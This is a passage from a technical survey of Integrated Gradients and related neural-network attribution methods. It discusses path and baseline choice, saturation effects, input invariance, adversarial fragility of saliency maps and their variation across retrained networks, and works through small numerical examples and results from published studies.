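The second row excludes the Shapley value only because it averages several paths. It satisfies every other condition in both rows. Ruling it out on principle requires an axiom like proportionality. For example, the neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) outputs 3 at the input (1, 3). IG divides this in proportion to the inputs, as (0.75, 2.25), while the Shapley value gives (0.5, 2.5). Proportionality makes sense for investors who put money into a common fund. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it looks less natural for a network's features, and they doubt that any single attribution method is best for every purpose.

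Proofs that IG is unique assume certain axioms, so they don't show that the straight-line path is right for a user who has no reason to want those axioms. Sarpong and Commey therefore list the path among the choices a study should report.

### How many steps

With m evenly spaced points on the line, a program's estimate of IG is:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂f(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1 to m

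The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) should get a score of 1 when the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. With five steps, the program evaluates the slope at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, and gets 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average slope is 0.4, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 0.8. For this function, any odd number of steps m gives a score of 1 − 1/m, so 21 steps are enough to get within 5% of the correct score.

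In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues recommended using 20 to 300 steps to approximate the integral. That range suited most of their models, but they used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation system because it was highly nonlinear.

Their check that the scores add up to the change in the output can miss errors that cancel. For f(x₁) − f(x₂) at (2, 2), with the same f, the correct scores are (1, −1), but five steps give (0.8, −0.8). Both pairs add up to 0, the exact change in the output, although each of the five-step scores is off by 20%. A better test is to double the number of steps and see whether individual scores change.

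### Scores from the flat part of the path

Parts of the path where the output hardly changes can dominate even an exact integral. Sundararajan and colleagues had already found in 2016 that once a photograph reaches 60% of its full brightness, the activations in Inception's deepest layer point in almost the same direction as they do at full brightness. The path beyond 60% seemed harmless, since IG was supposed to get its information from the part where the output rises.

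In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020), Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured this on 2,500 ImageNet photographs. They split each path at the point where the logit had made 90% of its total change, and computed IG scores separately for the steep part before it and the flat part after it. In Inception-v3, the split came on average 28% of the way along the path. The flat part accounted for a tenth of the change in the output, but its scores were about 2.5 times as large overall as those from the steep part. The ratio was about 1.8 for ResNet-50 and 1.7 for VGG-19. The complete IG map for Inception-v3 resembled the map from the flat part (cosine similarity 0.88) more than the map from the steep part (0.63).

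Features can receive large attributions from a stretch of the path where the output is flat, because their contributions can cancel. If a network's output includes the term 10(x₁ − x₂) and both features rise by 1, the term leaves the output unchanged, but x₁ receives +10 and x₂ receives −10. These scores are correct, so attributions from a flat stretch aren't necessarily wrong.

The evidence that it often does comes from a deletion test. Miglani and colleagues removed pixels in order of their scores, once from highest to lowest and once from lowest to highest, and measured the area between the two curves of the network's output. A larger area means a more informative ranking. On Inception-v3, the steep part scored 0.284, the whole path 0.249 and the flat part 0.157, and the order was the same for the other two networks. The steep part's maps also changed less when they added slight noise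 to the image.

Their variant, Split IG, therefore stops at the cut. Its scores add up to 90% of the change in the output, so it does not satisfy completeness exactly. It does not satisfy linearity either, because the sum of two networks generally has a different cut from either one. The gain over ordinary IG is modest, at 14% on Inception-v3 and 11% on VGG-19, and the test used to measure it has its own problems.

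Attributing the probability instead of the logit can have a similar effect. The softmax multiplies the slopes of the chosen class's logit by p(1 − p), where p is the probability. At p = 0.99 this factor is about 0.01, so the flat part of the path contributes little. But if the probability levels off at 0.6, the factor is 0.24 and most of the noise remains. Miglani and colleagues advise users to plot the output and the size of the gradient along the path before trusting the total.

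### Paths that avoid steep regions

*Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) traced some of the noise to images near the straight-line path. Many points on the path are very close to images that the network scores far higher or far lower. At these points, the gradient is large but points mostly away from the path, and it highlights pixels that have little to do with the object. Gradients at successive points tend to be similar, so the errors add up instead of cancelling.

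Guided IG builds its path step by step. At each step, it moves only some of the pixels that haven't yet reached their final values towards the input, namely the 10% with the smallest slopes. The path can end up far from the straight line, so users can set anchors, which are points on the line that the path must pass through. The steps for one image must run in sequence because each depends on the gradient at the previous one.

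Kapishnikov and colleagues show that Guided IG keeps completeness, Sensitivity, the dummy axiom, implementation invariance and symmetry. They leave additivity, a part of linearity, for further study, but a small example shows that it fails. Going from (0, 0) to (1, 1), Guided IG gives (½, ½) for x₁x₂ and (2, 0) for 2x₁. For the sum of the two functions, x₂ has the smaller slope at the start, so it moves first and gets no attribution. The result is (3, 0) instead of the (2½, ½) that additivity requires. The example also shows a bias toward features with steep slopes, which move last and get all the credit for their interactions with the others.

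One test scored saliency maps by how well they matched objects that people had marked in photographs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On one Inception network, IG scored 0.655, Guided IG 0.712 and Grad-CAM 0.761. On retinal images, Guided IG without anchors scored 0.619, below a simple edge detector at 0.643. With 20 anchors it scored 0.863, compared with 0.833 for IG.

They also tested each method on closed loops that run from an image through two random points and back. They argue that every pixel's true score for such a loop is zero. Measured against zero, Guided IG's squared error on Inception was about a quarter of IG's. This is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a rule that divides every change in the output equally among all pixels would have no error at all.

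Zhuo and Ge changed both the path and the baseline in *IG2* (2024), and one of their examples doesn't show that the new path was needed. The example uses the function max(x₁, x₂). On a straight line where x₂ is always the smaller feature, x₂ gets a score of zero. With their path and a baseline of (0, 1), it gets a non-zero score. But x₂ is the larger feature at that baseline, so a straight line from there would also give it a non-zero score, unless x₂ stayed at 1 along the whole line.

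### Dividing each step differently

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, keep the straight line and change how each step's result is shared out. If the output changes by δ in one step, feature i receives wᵢ × δ, with the weight

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

where gᵢ is the slope for feature i. The temperature τ controls how even the shares are. A low τ gives nearly everything to the features with the steepest slopes, and a high τ gives all features almost the same. They found that τ = 3 worked well on several networks.

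The weights add up to 1 at every step, so completeness holds for any number of steps. Checking completeness therefore no longer shows whether someone used too few.

The dummy axiom fails because exp(0) is 1, so an unused feature still gets a share of the total. For the function f = x₁ with an unused second feature, going from (0, 0) to (1, 1) with τ = 3, the scores are 0.58 for x₁ and 0.42 for x₂. A photograph has so many pixels that each unused one would get only a tiny share, but the unused pixels together could take much of the total. Linearity also fails, because doubling f changes the weights.

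The weights are also never negative, so at each step all features get scores with the same sign as the change in the output. For 2x₁ − x₂ at (1, 3), IG gives (2, −3), while this method gives (−0.73, −0.27), so x₁ gets the more negative score even though it raised the output. An appendix to the paper discusses a signed version.

In tests that add or remove pixels in order of their scores, the method beat the strongest competitor by an average of only 0.44% across six ImageNet networks. It matched the outlines of objects about 28% better than the next-best method, and its maps were about 55 times as stable when Myana and colleagues added slight noise to the image. Its maps were also far less noisy by two measures adapted from image processing. But a map can be stable and low in noise just because its scores are nearly uniform, and a map with the same score for every pixel would have no noise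 at all. Myana and colleagues warn that neither property guarantees faithfulness.

They also tested Guided IG on its own. On all six networks, it did worse than ordinary IG in the deletion test, and its maps overlapped less with the marked objects than ordinary IG's did. The advantage that Kapishnikov and colleagues measured in 2021 therefore doesn't seem to hold for newer networks and other tests.

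## The choice of baseline

Users of IG also have to choose a baseline, the starting point of the path. IG assigns zero attribution to any feature that equals its baseline value. In a photograph of a blackbird, an example from Lundstrom and colleagues, a black baseline therefore gives the black feathers zero attribution, even if the network relies on them.

### Where the credit goes instead

Suppose a network detects dark objects on bright backgrounds and has only two pixels, x₁ on the object and x₂ on the background, with 0 for black and 1 for white. Its output is f = x₂ − x₁. At the input (0, 1), a black object on a white background, the output is 1. The IG scores depend entirely on the baseline:

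| Baseline | Output at baseline | Score for the object | Score for the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| White (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reversed (1, 0) | −1 | 1 | 1 |

With the black baseline, the background receives all the attribution, although the network uses both pixels equally. Completeness holds in all four rows, so checking for it can't reveal that the object is missing from the map.

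Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to choose a baseline for which the network's output is close to zero, since the scores then add up to roughly the output itself. The black, white and grey baselines all meet that condition here. They also say the baseline should contain no signal. Otherwise someone could take a photograph of a microscope, alter it imperceptibly until the network's output for "elephant" is zero, and use it as the baseline for a picture of an elephant. The map could then show traces of the altered photograph. For images they recommend black over random noise, which also contains no objects, because they think black may give cleaner pictures of edges. Cleaner edges make a map more appealing but aren't evidence that it is accurate.

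Zero doesn't always mean a signal is absent. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar were 0, which would be fatal, IG with a baseline of zeros would attribute none of the predicted risk to it.

### Blurred, noisy and borrowed baselines

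Sturmfels and colleagues computed IG maps for Inception V4, an ImageNet classifier, with several kinds of baseline. With a black baseline, the map for a killer whale left out the black parts of the whale. With a baseline of another colour, the map left out pixels of that colour instead.

They tried to avoid this with the maximum distance baseline, which sets each pixel to the permitted value farthest from its input value, so that no pixel can match its baseline. But the resulting image still shows the object's outline, so it doesn't represent missing information. In the two-pixel example, this baseline is the reversed image (1, 0), for which the network outputs −1 instead of a neutral 0.

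A blurred copy of the input looks more like missing information to a person. However, blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, so a pixel in an even patch of colour hardly changes and gets a low score. Maps made with this baseline therefore emphasise edges and fine texture, even if the network doesn't rely on them.

A baseline of random noise avoids this bias. Sturmfels and colleagues drew each baseline pixel either uniformly from all permitted values or from a Gaussian distribution centred on that pixel's value in the input. In any one draw, some baseline pixels happen to land close to their input values and get almost no credit, which leaves specks in the map. Averaging the maps over many draws removes the specks.

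With Gaussian noise, averaging can remove much more than that. For a linear model such as 2x₁ − x₂, the scores average to zero for every feature, because the baselines are distributed symmetrically around the input. Completeness explains this because the average output over the baselines equals the output for the input itself, leaving no difference to divide among the features. Clipping the noise to the permitted range changes this result somewhat.

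They also used training photographs as baselines. To compare the baselines, they removed the highest-scoring pixels from 1,000 correctly classified photographs and measured how far the logit fell. Training photographs and evenly distributed noise did better than most others. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them, so the result depended partly on how closely the test resembled the baseline. Sturmfels and colleagues did not name a best baseline.

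### Two encodings of the same digits

A baseline of zero can represent different images, depending on how a program stores the pixels. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues proposed input invariance, which requires that attributions must not change if someone re-encodes the input and the model fully compensates.

They trained a network on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. It had three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons each. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that the values ran from −1 to 0, and built a network for the new encoding by copying every weight and changing only the biases in the first layer. If m is the shift and a neuron has weights w and bias b, its new bias is b − w · m, and its weighted sum stays the same:

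w · (x + m) + b − w · m = w · x + b

Both networks were 98.3% accurate and gave the same output for every digit.

The gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for the two networks. So did PatternNet, which estimates from the data what pattern in the input drives each neuron. Gradient × input, LRP and IG with a baseline of zeros gave different maps. IG gave identical maps when the baseline was black, which Kindermans and colleagues defined as the lowest pixel value in the dataset. SmoothGrad had the same result as the method whose maps it averaged.

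A model with one variable reproduces the pattern. Let f₁(x) = 2x and f₂(x) = 2x + 2. If we subtract 1 from each input before giving it to f₂, it gives the same output as f₁ does for the original input. The input 0.5 becomes −0.5, and the lowest input value changes from 0 to −1.

| | f₁ at 0.5 | f₂ at −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient × input | 1 | −1 |
| IG, baseline of zero | 1 | −1 |
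| IG, lowest value as baseline | 1 | 1 |

The score of −1 is correct because 0 is white, not black, in the shifted encoding. The model outputs 2 for a white pixel and 1 for the grey pixel in the input, and the IG score is the difference, 1 − 2 = −1. The original model also gets −1 if the baseline is white, since f₁(0.5) − f₁(1) = −1.

### The checkerboard and the cat

The black baseline passed this test only because the shift was the same for every pixel. Kindermans and colleagues next added a checkerboard pattern to every image and again adjusted the biases to cancel it. The baseline still had the same value everywhere, so a pixel that was originally black could now differ from it just because it lay on a bright square. Such a pixel got a non-zero score if the network's average slope for it wasn't zero. The checkerboard appeared in the IG maps with every baseline they tried.

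They then made a map show a cat. They started from a drawing of a cat, with value sᵢ at pixel i, and one particular digit image x. The shift for each pixel was

mᵢ = sᵢ / (∂f₁/∂xᵢ) − xᵢ

Adding the shift to the digit gives sᵢ / (∂f₁/∂xᵢ). Gradient × input multiplies this by the slope, ∂f₁/∂xᵢ, which gives exactly sᵢ, the cat. Kindermans and colleagues limited the shift to between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit stayed visible in the input. Although they had designed the shift for gradient × input, the cat also appeared in the maps from LRP and from IG with both baselines. Of the methods they tested that divide up the output, only PatternAttribution, which several of them had helped develop, was unaffected. It relies on how a neuron's inputs vary together with its output, which adding a constant to the inputs doesn't change.

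A person would notice a cat in a saliency map of a handwritten digit. Kindermans and colleagues worry more about audio and language models, where a similarly distorted attribution might look like any other list of scores.

### Moving the baseline with the encoding

In these experiments, the researchers shifted the input and adjusted the model, but the baseline either stayed at zero or kept one value for all pixels. If the baseline shifts by the same m as the input, IG gives the same scores in both encodings. The difference between input and baseline is the same as before:

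(x + m) − (x′ + m) = x − x′

Each point on the new path is a point on the old path plus m, and since f₂(z + m) = f₁(z) for every z, the slopes at the two points are equal. Both factors in the IG formula are therefore unchanged.

This argument holds even if m varies from pixel to pixel, so it covers the checkerboard and the cat. For the checkerboard, the moved baseline is a picture of a checkerboard, because a black image becomes one in the new encoding.

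This is a case of affine scale invariance, the axiom about changing units from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Six years before the MNIST experiment, Sun and Sundararajan (2011) proved in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* that a class of path methods, including IG's counterpart in cost sharing, satisfies this axiom.

Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, made the same reply to Kindermans and colleagues. Tan argued that the comparison between black and zero was unfair because the black baseline moved with the input and the zero baseline did not. When Tan moved the zero baseline too, the uniform shift no longer changed the map. But Tan reported that moving the baseline did not restore the map after a cross-shaped shift, and concluded that such a shift creates an entirely new model. That conflicts with the derivation above. If the biases fully compensated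 for the cross, the maps should have matched, so the experiment probably contained an error. Tan's supporting evidence, a graph of the network's uncertainty about images of a single uniform value, doesn't settle the question either, because after a cross-shaped shift those images correspond to different images in the original encoding.

The result of the MNIST experiment thus comes from an unstated choice of baseline, not an error in the integral. It is more damaging for gradient × input, which always compares with zero and has no adjustable baseline. The problem can also arise in ordinary use of IG, because many programs rescale images before passing them to the network. Tan's own MNIST networks used pixel values from −0.42 to 2.82, so a baseline of zeros was a dark grey, about 13% of the way from black to white. On one of these networks, the zero baseline scored 0.272 in Tan's test of map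 quality and the black baseline scored 0.250.

### Averaging over many baselines

Expected gradients replaces the single baseline with examples drawn at random from the training data. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, introduced it partly because a black baseline hides black pixels. The score for feature i is the average

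EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ]

over random training examples x′ and random values of α between 0 and 1. Each sample needs only one gradient, computed at one random point on the way from one random example to the input.

The scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over the training examples, so they divide up the difference between this input's output and the typical one. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that averaging IG over any distribution of baselines preserves implementation invariance, linearity and the dummy axiom, along with adapted versions of completeness, Sensitivity and symmetry.

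Expected gradients also satisfies input invariance for every shift in the MNIST experiments, including the checkerboard and the cat. Its baselines are training examples, which go through the same encoding as the input and so shift with it. This seems a stronger argument for the method than the one about black pixels.

Averaging over baselines doesn't fully remove the blindness. In a linear model with coefficients wᵢ, expected gradients gives feature i a score of wᵢ times the difference between its value and its training-data average. This is the same as IG with the average example as its baseline, so a feature that has exactly its average value gets zero. For the two-pixel network, if both pixels average 0.5 in the training data, the black object and the white background each score 0.5, as with the grey baseline. In a nonlinear network, the slope varies from one baseline to another, so the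 differences above and below the average need not cancel.

Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with IG on 18 measures of how well each method found the important features in synthetic data. Expected gradients did better on 17 of them, but the largest gain was about 7% and several were below 2%. The reported p-value of 0.000072 comes from a test that treats the 18 results as independent. Many of the measures are close variants of one another, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

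The method also needs more computation after training, because it averages over baselines as well as points along the paths. Sturmfels and colleagues found that with the same number of samples, its scores were further from satisfying completeness than IG's. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) argues that expected gradients often gives too much importance to irrelevant background. This is plausible, since each baseline photograph's background differs from the input's. But one has to know that the network ignores the background before calling the background's score too high.

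### Several baselines, or one clear question

Lundstrom and colleagues mention a TensorFlow tutorial that averages the maps from a black and a white baseline. In the two-pixel example, the average is 0.5 for each pixel, which hides the fact that the background gets all the credit with the black baseline and the object gets it all with the white one. Showing the two maps side by side is more informative because it lets readers see this dependence on the baseline.

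*Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) takes this approach with a network that detects depression from recordings of brain activity. It computes IG scores for 4,000 correctly identified test samples, once with a baseline of zeros and once with a baseline of random noise. The zeros represent no signal, while the noise has the same mean and variance as the training data but lacks its patterns over time. Features that score highly with both baselines are safer to report than features that score highly with only one. But agreement doesn't prove that the scores are faithful to the network, since both baselines might be unlike anything in its training data.

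A user can also treat the baseline as part of the question. IG has no single answer to "Why did the network output 0.9 for this patient?" Asking "Why 0.9 for this patient and 0.2 for that one?" makes the second patient the baseline and leaves only the path to choose. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) counts this as an advantage of methods with an explicit baseline. For a weather model, it suggests using the average conditions for the time of year, a reference forecast, or another forecast from the same set of simulations, each of which is reasonable for a different purpose.

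The same paper applies IG to the Lorenz-63 system, three equations known for chaotic behaviour, with the system's average state as the baseline. All three variables got low scores near the centre of the system's range. This is expected if those states are close to the baseline, so a reader who knew the baseline would not conclude that the variables stop mattering there. The paper also warns that an average state may never occur in reality, especially when there are many variables. A network can behave unpredictably on inputs unlike its training data, even when the question is stated clearly.

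Sarpong and Commey's ten-item reporting checklist includes the choice of baseline. Following the checklist takes almost no effort and would have resolved the apparent paradox in the MNIST experiment, provided that the baseline was reported as "black" or "white" and not just "zero".

### No accepted rule

Recent proposals for how to choose a baseline contradict each other. *FRInGe* (2026) calls the baseline "not a benign implementation detail" and describes earlier remedies that average over baselines, construct sets of them, or weight some more than others.

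Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, argue for returning to an all-zero input as the baseline. They say that people and models understand an image through its pixel values, for which the implicit reference is 0, just as people measure a car's speed relative to the road. They concede that a black image doesn't make a network's output zero. DETR, an object-detection network, still returns boxes and class scores for a black image, so they measure its outputs for other images relative to those. Their argument assumes that 0 means black, but in the shifted MNIST encoding it means white. A black baseline can still be a sensible choice, but it needs a justification other than the number 0.

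Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, want the baseline to be neutral for the network rather than for people. For a network that chooses between two classes, they look for points where the network gives each class a probability of 0.5. Among those that resemble the training data, they pick the one closest to the input. They think scores are unreliable when the path from the baseline to the input crosses back and forth between the classes, and this choice of baseline makes such crossings less likely.

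Their search finds such points by stepping towards random examples of whichever class is currently less likely, taking smaller steps as the probabilities approach 0.5. They tested it only on synthetic data, including simulated brain images in which 53 of 5,290 pixels were informative. They say nobody has yet proposed a general solution.

Choosing the closest neutral point has a drawback that is easy to see in a linear model. Suppose the network picks a class according to whether 2x₁ − x₂ is positive, and the input is (1, 3), where the sum is −1. The closest neutral point is (1.4, 2.8), which gives scores of (−0.8, −0.2). The baseline (0, 0) is also neutral and gives (2, −3). With the closest point, x₁ always gets 80% of the total and x₂ gets 20%, whatever their values, because the shares depend only on the squared coefficients. Morasso and colleagues wanted all the scores to support the predicted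 class, and in a linear model they do. But the scores mostly describe the model's slopes, and the map can't show that one feature supported the prediction while another opposed it. To recover that information, Morasso and colleagues recommend examining the average gradient and the distance from the baseline separately.

Tan's maximum entropy baseline is also meant to be neutral for the network. It is the input for which the predicted probabilities are as even as possible, found by repeatedly adjusting an image. This could produce the kind of specially crafted image that Sundararajan and colleagues warned about. Tan compared this baseline with others on three image classifiers by replacing high-scoring pixels and measuring how uncertain the network became. The full version did best on one network, a version restricted to a single uniform value on another, and Gaussian noise on the third. The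 replacement pixels came from the maximum entropy baseline, so the test may have favoured it.

The best choice can also depend on the path. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested three baselines on 500 ImageNet photographs, using the classifier ResNet18. Higher scores are better:

| Method | Zero | Average colour | Blurred input |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
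| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral IG, the paper's new method | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

For ordinary IG, changing the baseline from zero to the blurred image almost doubled the score. Each of the three methods did best with a different baseline, so a rule for choosing a baseline that worked well for IG might not work well for its variants.

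## Maps that change after small changes to the input or retraining

A small change to the input can reverse the sign of a gradient attribution without changing the output. For example, f(x) = |x| outputs 0.01 at both x = −0.01 and x = 0.01, but its gradient is −1 at the first point and 1 at the second.

IG gives the same score at both points. With one feature and a baseline of 0, completeness requires the score to equal the output. With two features, IG scores can also change abruptly. For max(x₁, x₂) and a baseline of (0, 0), only the larger feature has a non-zero slope along the path. IG therefore gives (0, 1.01) at the input (1, 1.01), but (1.01, 0) at (1.01, 1). All the credit moves from x₂ to x₁, although the output is 1.01 at both inputs.

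### Rearranging the map of a photograph

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017, conference version 2019), Ghorbani, Abid and Zou produced similar jumps in the saliency maps of image classifiers. They took 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet labelled correctly and searched for slight alterations that would change the saliency map but not the label. No pixel value could change by more than a fixed limit, such as 8 on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 255. They tested the gradient, IG and DeepLIFT.

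One search for small changes to the image lowered the scores of the most highlighted pixels, another moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third moved the highlights into a chosen area. In one example, the network still labelled the altered photograph "trailer truck", but the maps from all three saliency methods now highlighted a cloud above the truck.

The researchers measured the change by rank correlation and by the overlap between the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after. Randomly raising or lowering every pixel by 8, without searching for a damaging alteration, cut the average overlap to under 30% for all three methods. Two unrelated maps of a 50,000-pixel photograph would share about 2% of their top pixels, so the random changes preserved some of the ranking. They also left the overall shape of the maps largely intact, so a viewer would notice less change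 than one might expect from the overlap. The deliberate alterations reduced both measures much further. IG was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate.

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute this sensitivity partly to the large number of pixels in an image. In their simplest model, a single neuron g(w · x), shifting each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes w · x by ε × Σ|wᵢ|. If w has length 1 and its n weights are equal in size, that sum is √n, or about 388 for a colour image with 150,528 values. Many invisible changes can therefore add up to a large change in the gradient. But the gradient of a single neuron is always a multiple of w, so every entry scales by the same factor and the map looks the same after rescaling. A change to the input can rearrange the map only if it affects some neurons more than others.

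### How far curvature lets a map move

In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) altered images to produce saliency maps they had chosen in advance. For example, they altered a photograph of a dog until its saliency map looked like that of a cat photograph. Unlike the constant shifts in the MNIST experiments, this required no change to the network. They tried 100 images for each of six methods on VGG-16 (the gradient, gradient × input, IG, guided backpropagation, LRP with the z⁺ rule, and PatternAttribution). The altered images looked almost the same as the originals and kept their labels, and the median change in the network's output was around 0.001.

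Their explanation is geometric. The inputs that share one output value form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. For max(x₁, x₂), the inputs with an output of 1.01 form two straight lines that meet at a right angle, and the gradient turns by 90 degrees at the corner. Dombrowski and colleagues considered only the gradient's direction, n(x) = ∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖, and proved that for two nearby points p and q on the same surface

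‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ| × d(p, q)

where λ is the surface's largest curvature near the points and d is the distance between them along the surface. A ReLU network has sharp corners, where the curvature is infinite, so the bound places no limit on the map. The softplus function rounds the corners off:

softplus(x) = (1/β) × log(1 + exp(βx))

Softplus is almost the same as the ReLU when β is large and bends more gently when β is small. The network's curvature can't exceed β times a constant that depends on its weights.

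Replacing the ReLU in max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ with softplus (β = 1) removes the jump in both the gradient and the IG scores. When the input moves from (1, 1.01) to (1.01, 1), the gradient changes from (0.4975, 0.5025) to (0.5025, 0.4975), and the IG scores change from about (0.50, 0.51) to (0.51, 0.50).

Dombrowski and colleagues use softplus only to compute the map and keep the original network for predictions. On manipulated images, softplus with a β of around 1 restored maps close to the originals. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly, but with much less success. SmoothGrad had a similar effect. For a single ReLU neuron, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that averaging gradients over a suitable kind of noise gives exactly the softplus gradient. Softplus takes less computation because it needs one backward pass instead of SmoothGrad's 10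 to 50.

However, the smoothed map describes a different function. At (1, 1.01), a small enough change in x₁ doesn't affect the original output, but the smoothed gradient gives x₁ almost half the total. That share is misleading for small changes in x₁ but reasonable for large ones, since raising x₁ by 1 would raise the output by 0.99.

Attackers aren't limited to the input: *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) showed that people can also train models to give misleading maps.

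### Same accuracy, different maps

Training starts from random weights and usually takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different networks. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of the classifier ResNet18 on ten ImageNet classes. All 30 were between 87.4% and 89.1% accurate. For each photograph, they computed a signal-to-noise ratio

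SNR = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where μ is the average of the 30 maps and σ lists each pixel's standard deviation across them. Below 1, the differences between the networks outweigh what their maps have in common. LIME, in the table, is a method that fits a simple model to the network's outputs for altered copies of the input.

| Method | Mean SNR |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, last layers | 2.363 |
| LIME | 0.997 |
| IG | 0.695 |
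| SmoothGrad applied to IG | 0.681 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.650 |
| Gradient | 0.589 |
| SHAP | 0.386 |

A ratio of 0.589 implies a cosine similarity of about 0.26 between the gradient maps of two networks. Only Grad-CAM exceeded 1 on any of the networks and datasets tested. Its higher ratios may partly come from dropping negative values, because scores that are never negative can't cancel in the average. A method that ignored the network would have an infinite ratio, because its maps would be the same for every network.

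When Woerl and colleagues fixed the starting weights and let only the rest of the training vary, the gradient's ratio rose from 0.694 to 0.830, so both sources of randomness matter. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) tested whether randomness left over from the starting weights explained why gradients highlight uninformative pixels, and reports that these weights have little effect on the gradients after training. Both findings can hold if the starting weights affect which solution training reaches without leaving their own pattern in the map.

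Averaging the maps of n networks raises the ratio by a factor of √n, or about 5.5 for 30 networks. The averaged map shows what the networks have in common, so it may not describe any one of them well.

Two networks can even assign the same label to every input and have unrelated gradients. For x between 0.1 and 1, the functions x and 2 − x are both positive, so classifying by the sign of either function gives the same class, though their slopes are opposite. Black, Leino and Fredrikson proved in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) that for any two-class classifier there is another with the same labels and almost any chosen gradients, except close to the boundary between the classes.

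Retrained networks also disagreed on real data. Networks that predicted credit risk from a small German dataset shared on average only 27% of their five highest-scoring features for the same applicant, compared with 20% for two different applicants within a single network. On a larger dataset called Adult, retrained networks shared 83%. Some of the disagreement on the German data arose because the networks also made different predictions. For 57% of the test cases, at least one pair of the 24 networks compared gave different answers.

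In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) compared only networks that predicted the same class for the same input, so differences in predicted class could not explain differences in the maps. They trained pools of 100 networks and varied one thing at a time: the starting weights, the order of the examples, or dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Networks with similar accuracy still differed in which features scored highly under the gradient, IG, LRP and occlusion, which covers parts of the input. On tabular data, varying the starting weights generally produced the least agreement. On images, the level of agreement differed less between the three sources of randomness.

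Coarser summaries can be more stable than pixel-level maps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) ranks regions of an image instead of single pixels, and most of the correlations it computes between rankings stayed highly stable when the networks were trained from different random seeds.

### A reliability index

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, proposed a way to score stability. Their Explanation Reliability Index requires that attributions change little

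- when someone adds slight noise to the input,
- when one feature nearly duplicates another,
- between successive versions of a model or retrained copies of it,
- when the data shift slightly, including from one moment to the next.

For each kind of change, the index is 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ, the drift, is the average distance between the attributions before and after. A drift of 0 gives a perfect score of 1. These are the drifts for a network trained on recordings of brain activity:

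| Method | Noise | Duplicate features | Time | Model versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.997 | 0.971 | 0.024 | 0.682 |
| SHAP | 0.949 | 0.914 | 0.012 | 0.841 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.998 | 0.972 | 0.026 | 0.968 |
| Random scores | 7.066 | 7.091 | 0.004 | 0.602 |

IG's index for noise is therefore about 0.50 here, compared with 0.992 on small photographs. Sengupta and colleagues warn that drift in images isn't directly comparable with drift in other data, so we can't conclude from these numbers that IG is steadier on images.

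MCIR, a method that accounts for statistical dependence between features, had the best results. However, its drift is zero by construction, so the zeros in the paper's table are not a test result. The random scores should have come last everywhere, but they drifted less than IG, SHAP and DeepLIFT over time and between model versions. One entry for SHAP on another dataset is −0.289, but an average distance can't be negative.

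The requirement about duplicates is also open to dispute. When the researchers duplicated a sensor reading, IG split the score almost evenly between the copies. They count this as a failure, but the split is accurate if the network uses both copies.

Sengupta and colleagues call reliability necessary for a useful explanation but not sufficient, since a constant map gets a perfect score on their reliability index. One of their results casts doubt on whether it is necessary. Gradient × input scored only 0.205 for stability over time, yet a model built on its top features explained 87% of the variation in the target.

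### Training networks to have steadier maps

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) changed the network rather than the saliency methods. They used adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered slightly to cause as much error as possible. In some networks they also added a block that blurs the grids of activations after the first layers and adds the result to the unblurred grids.

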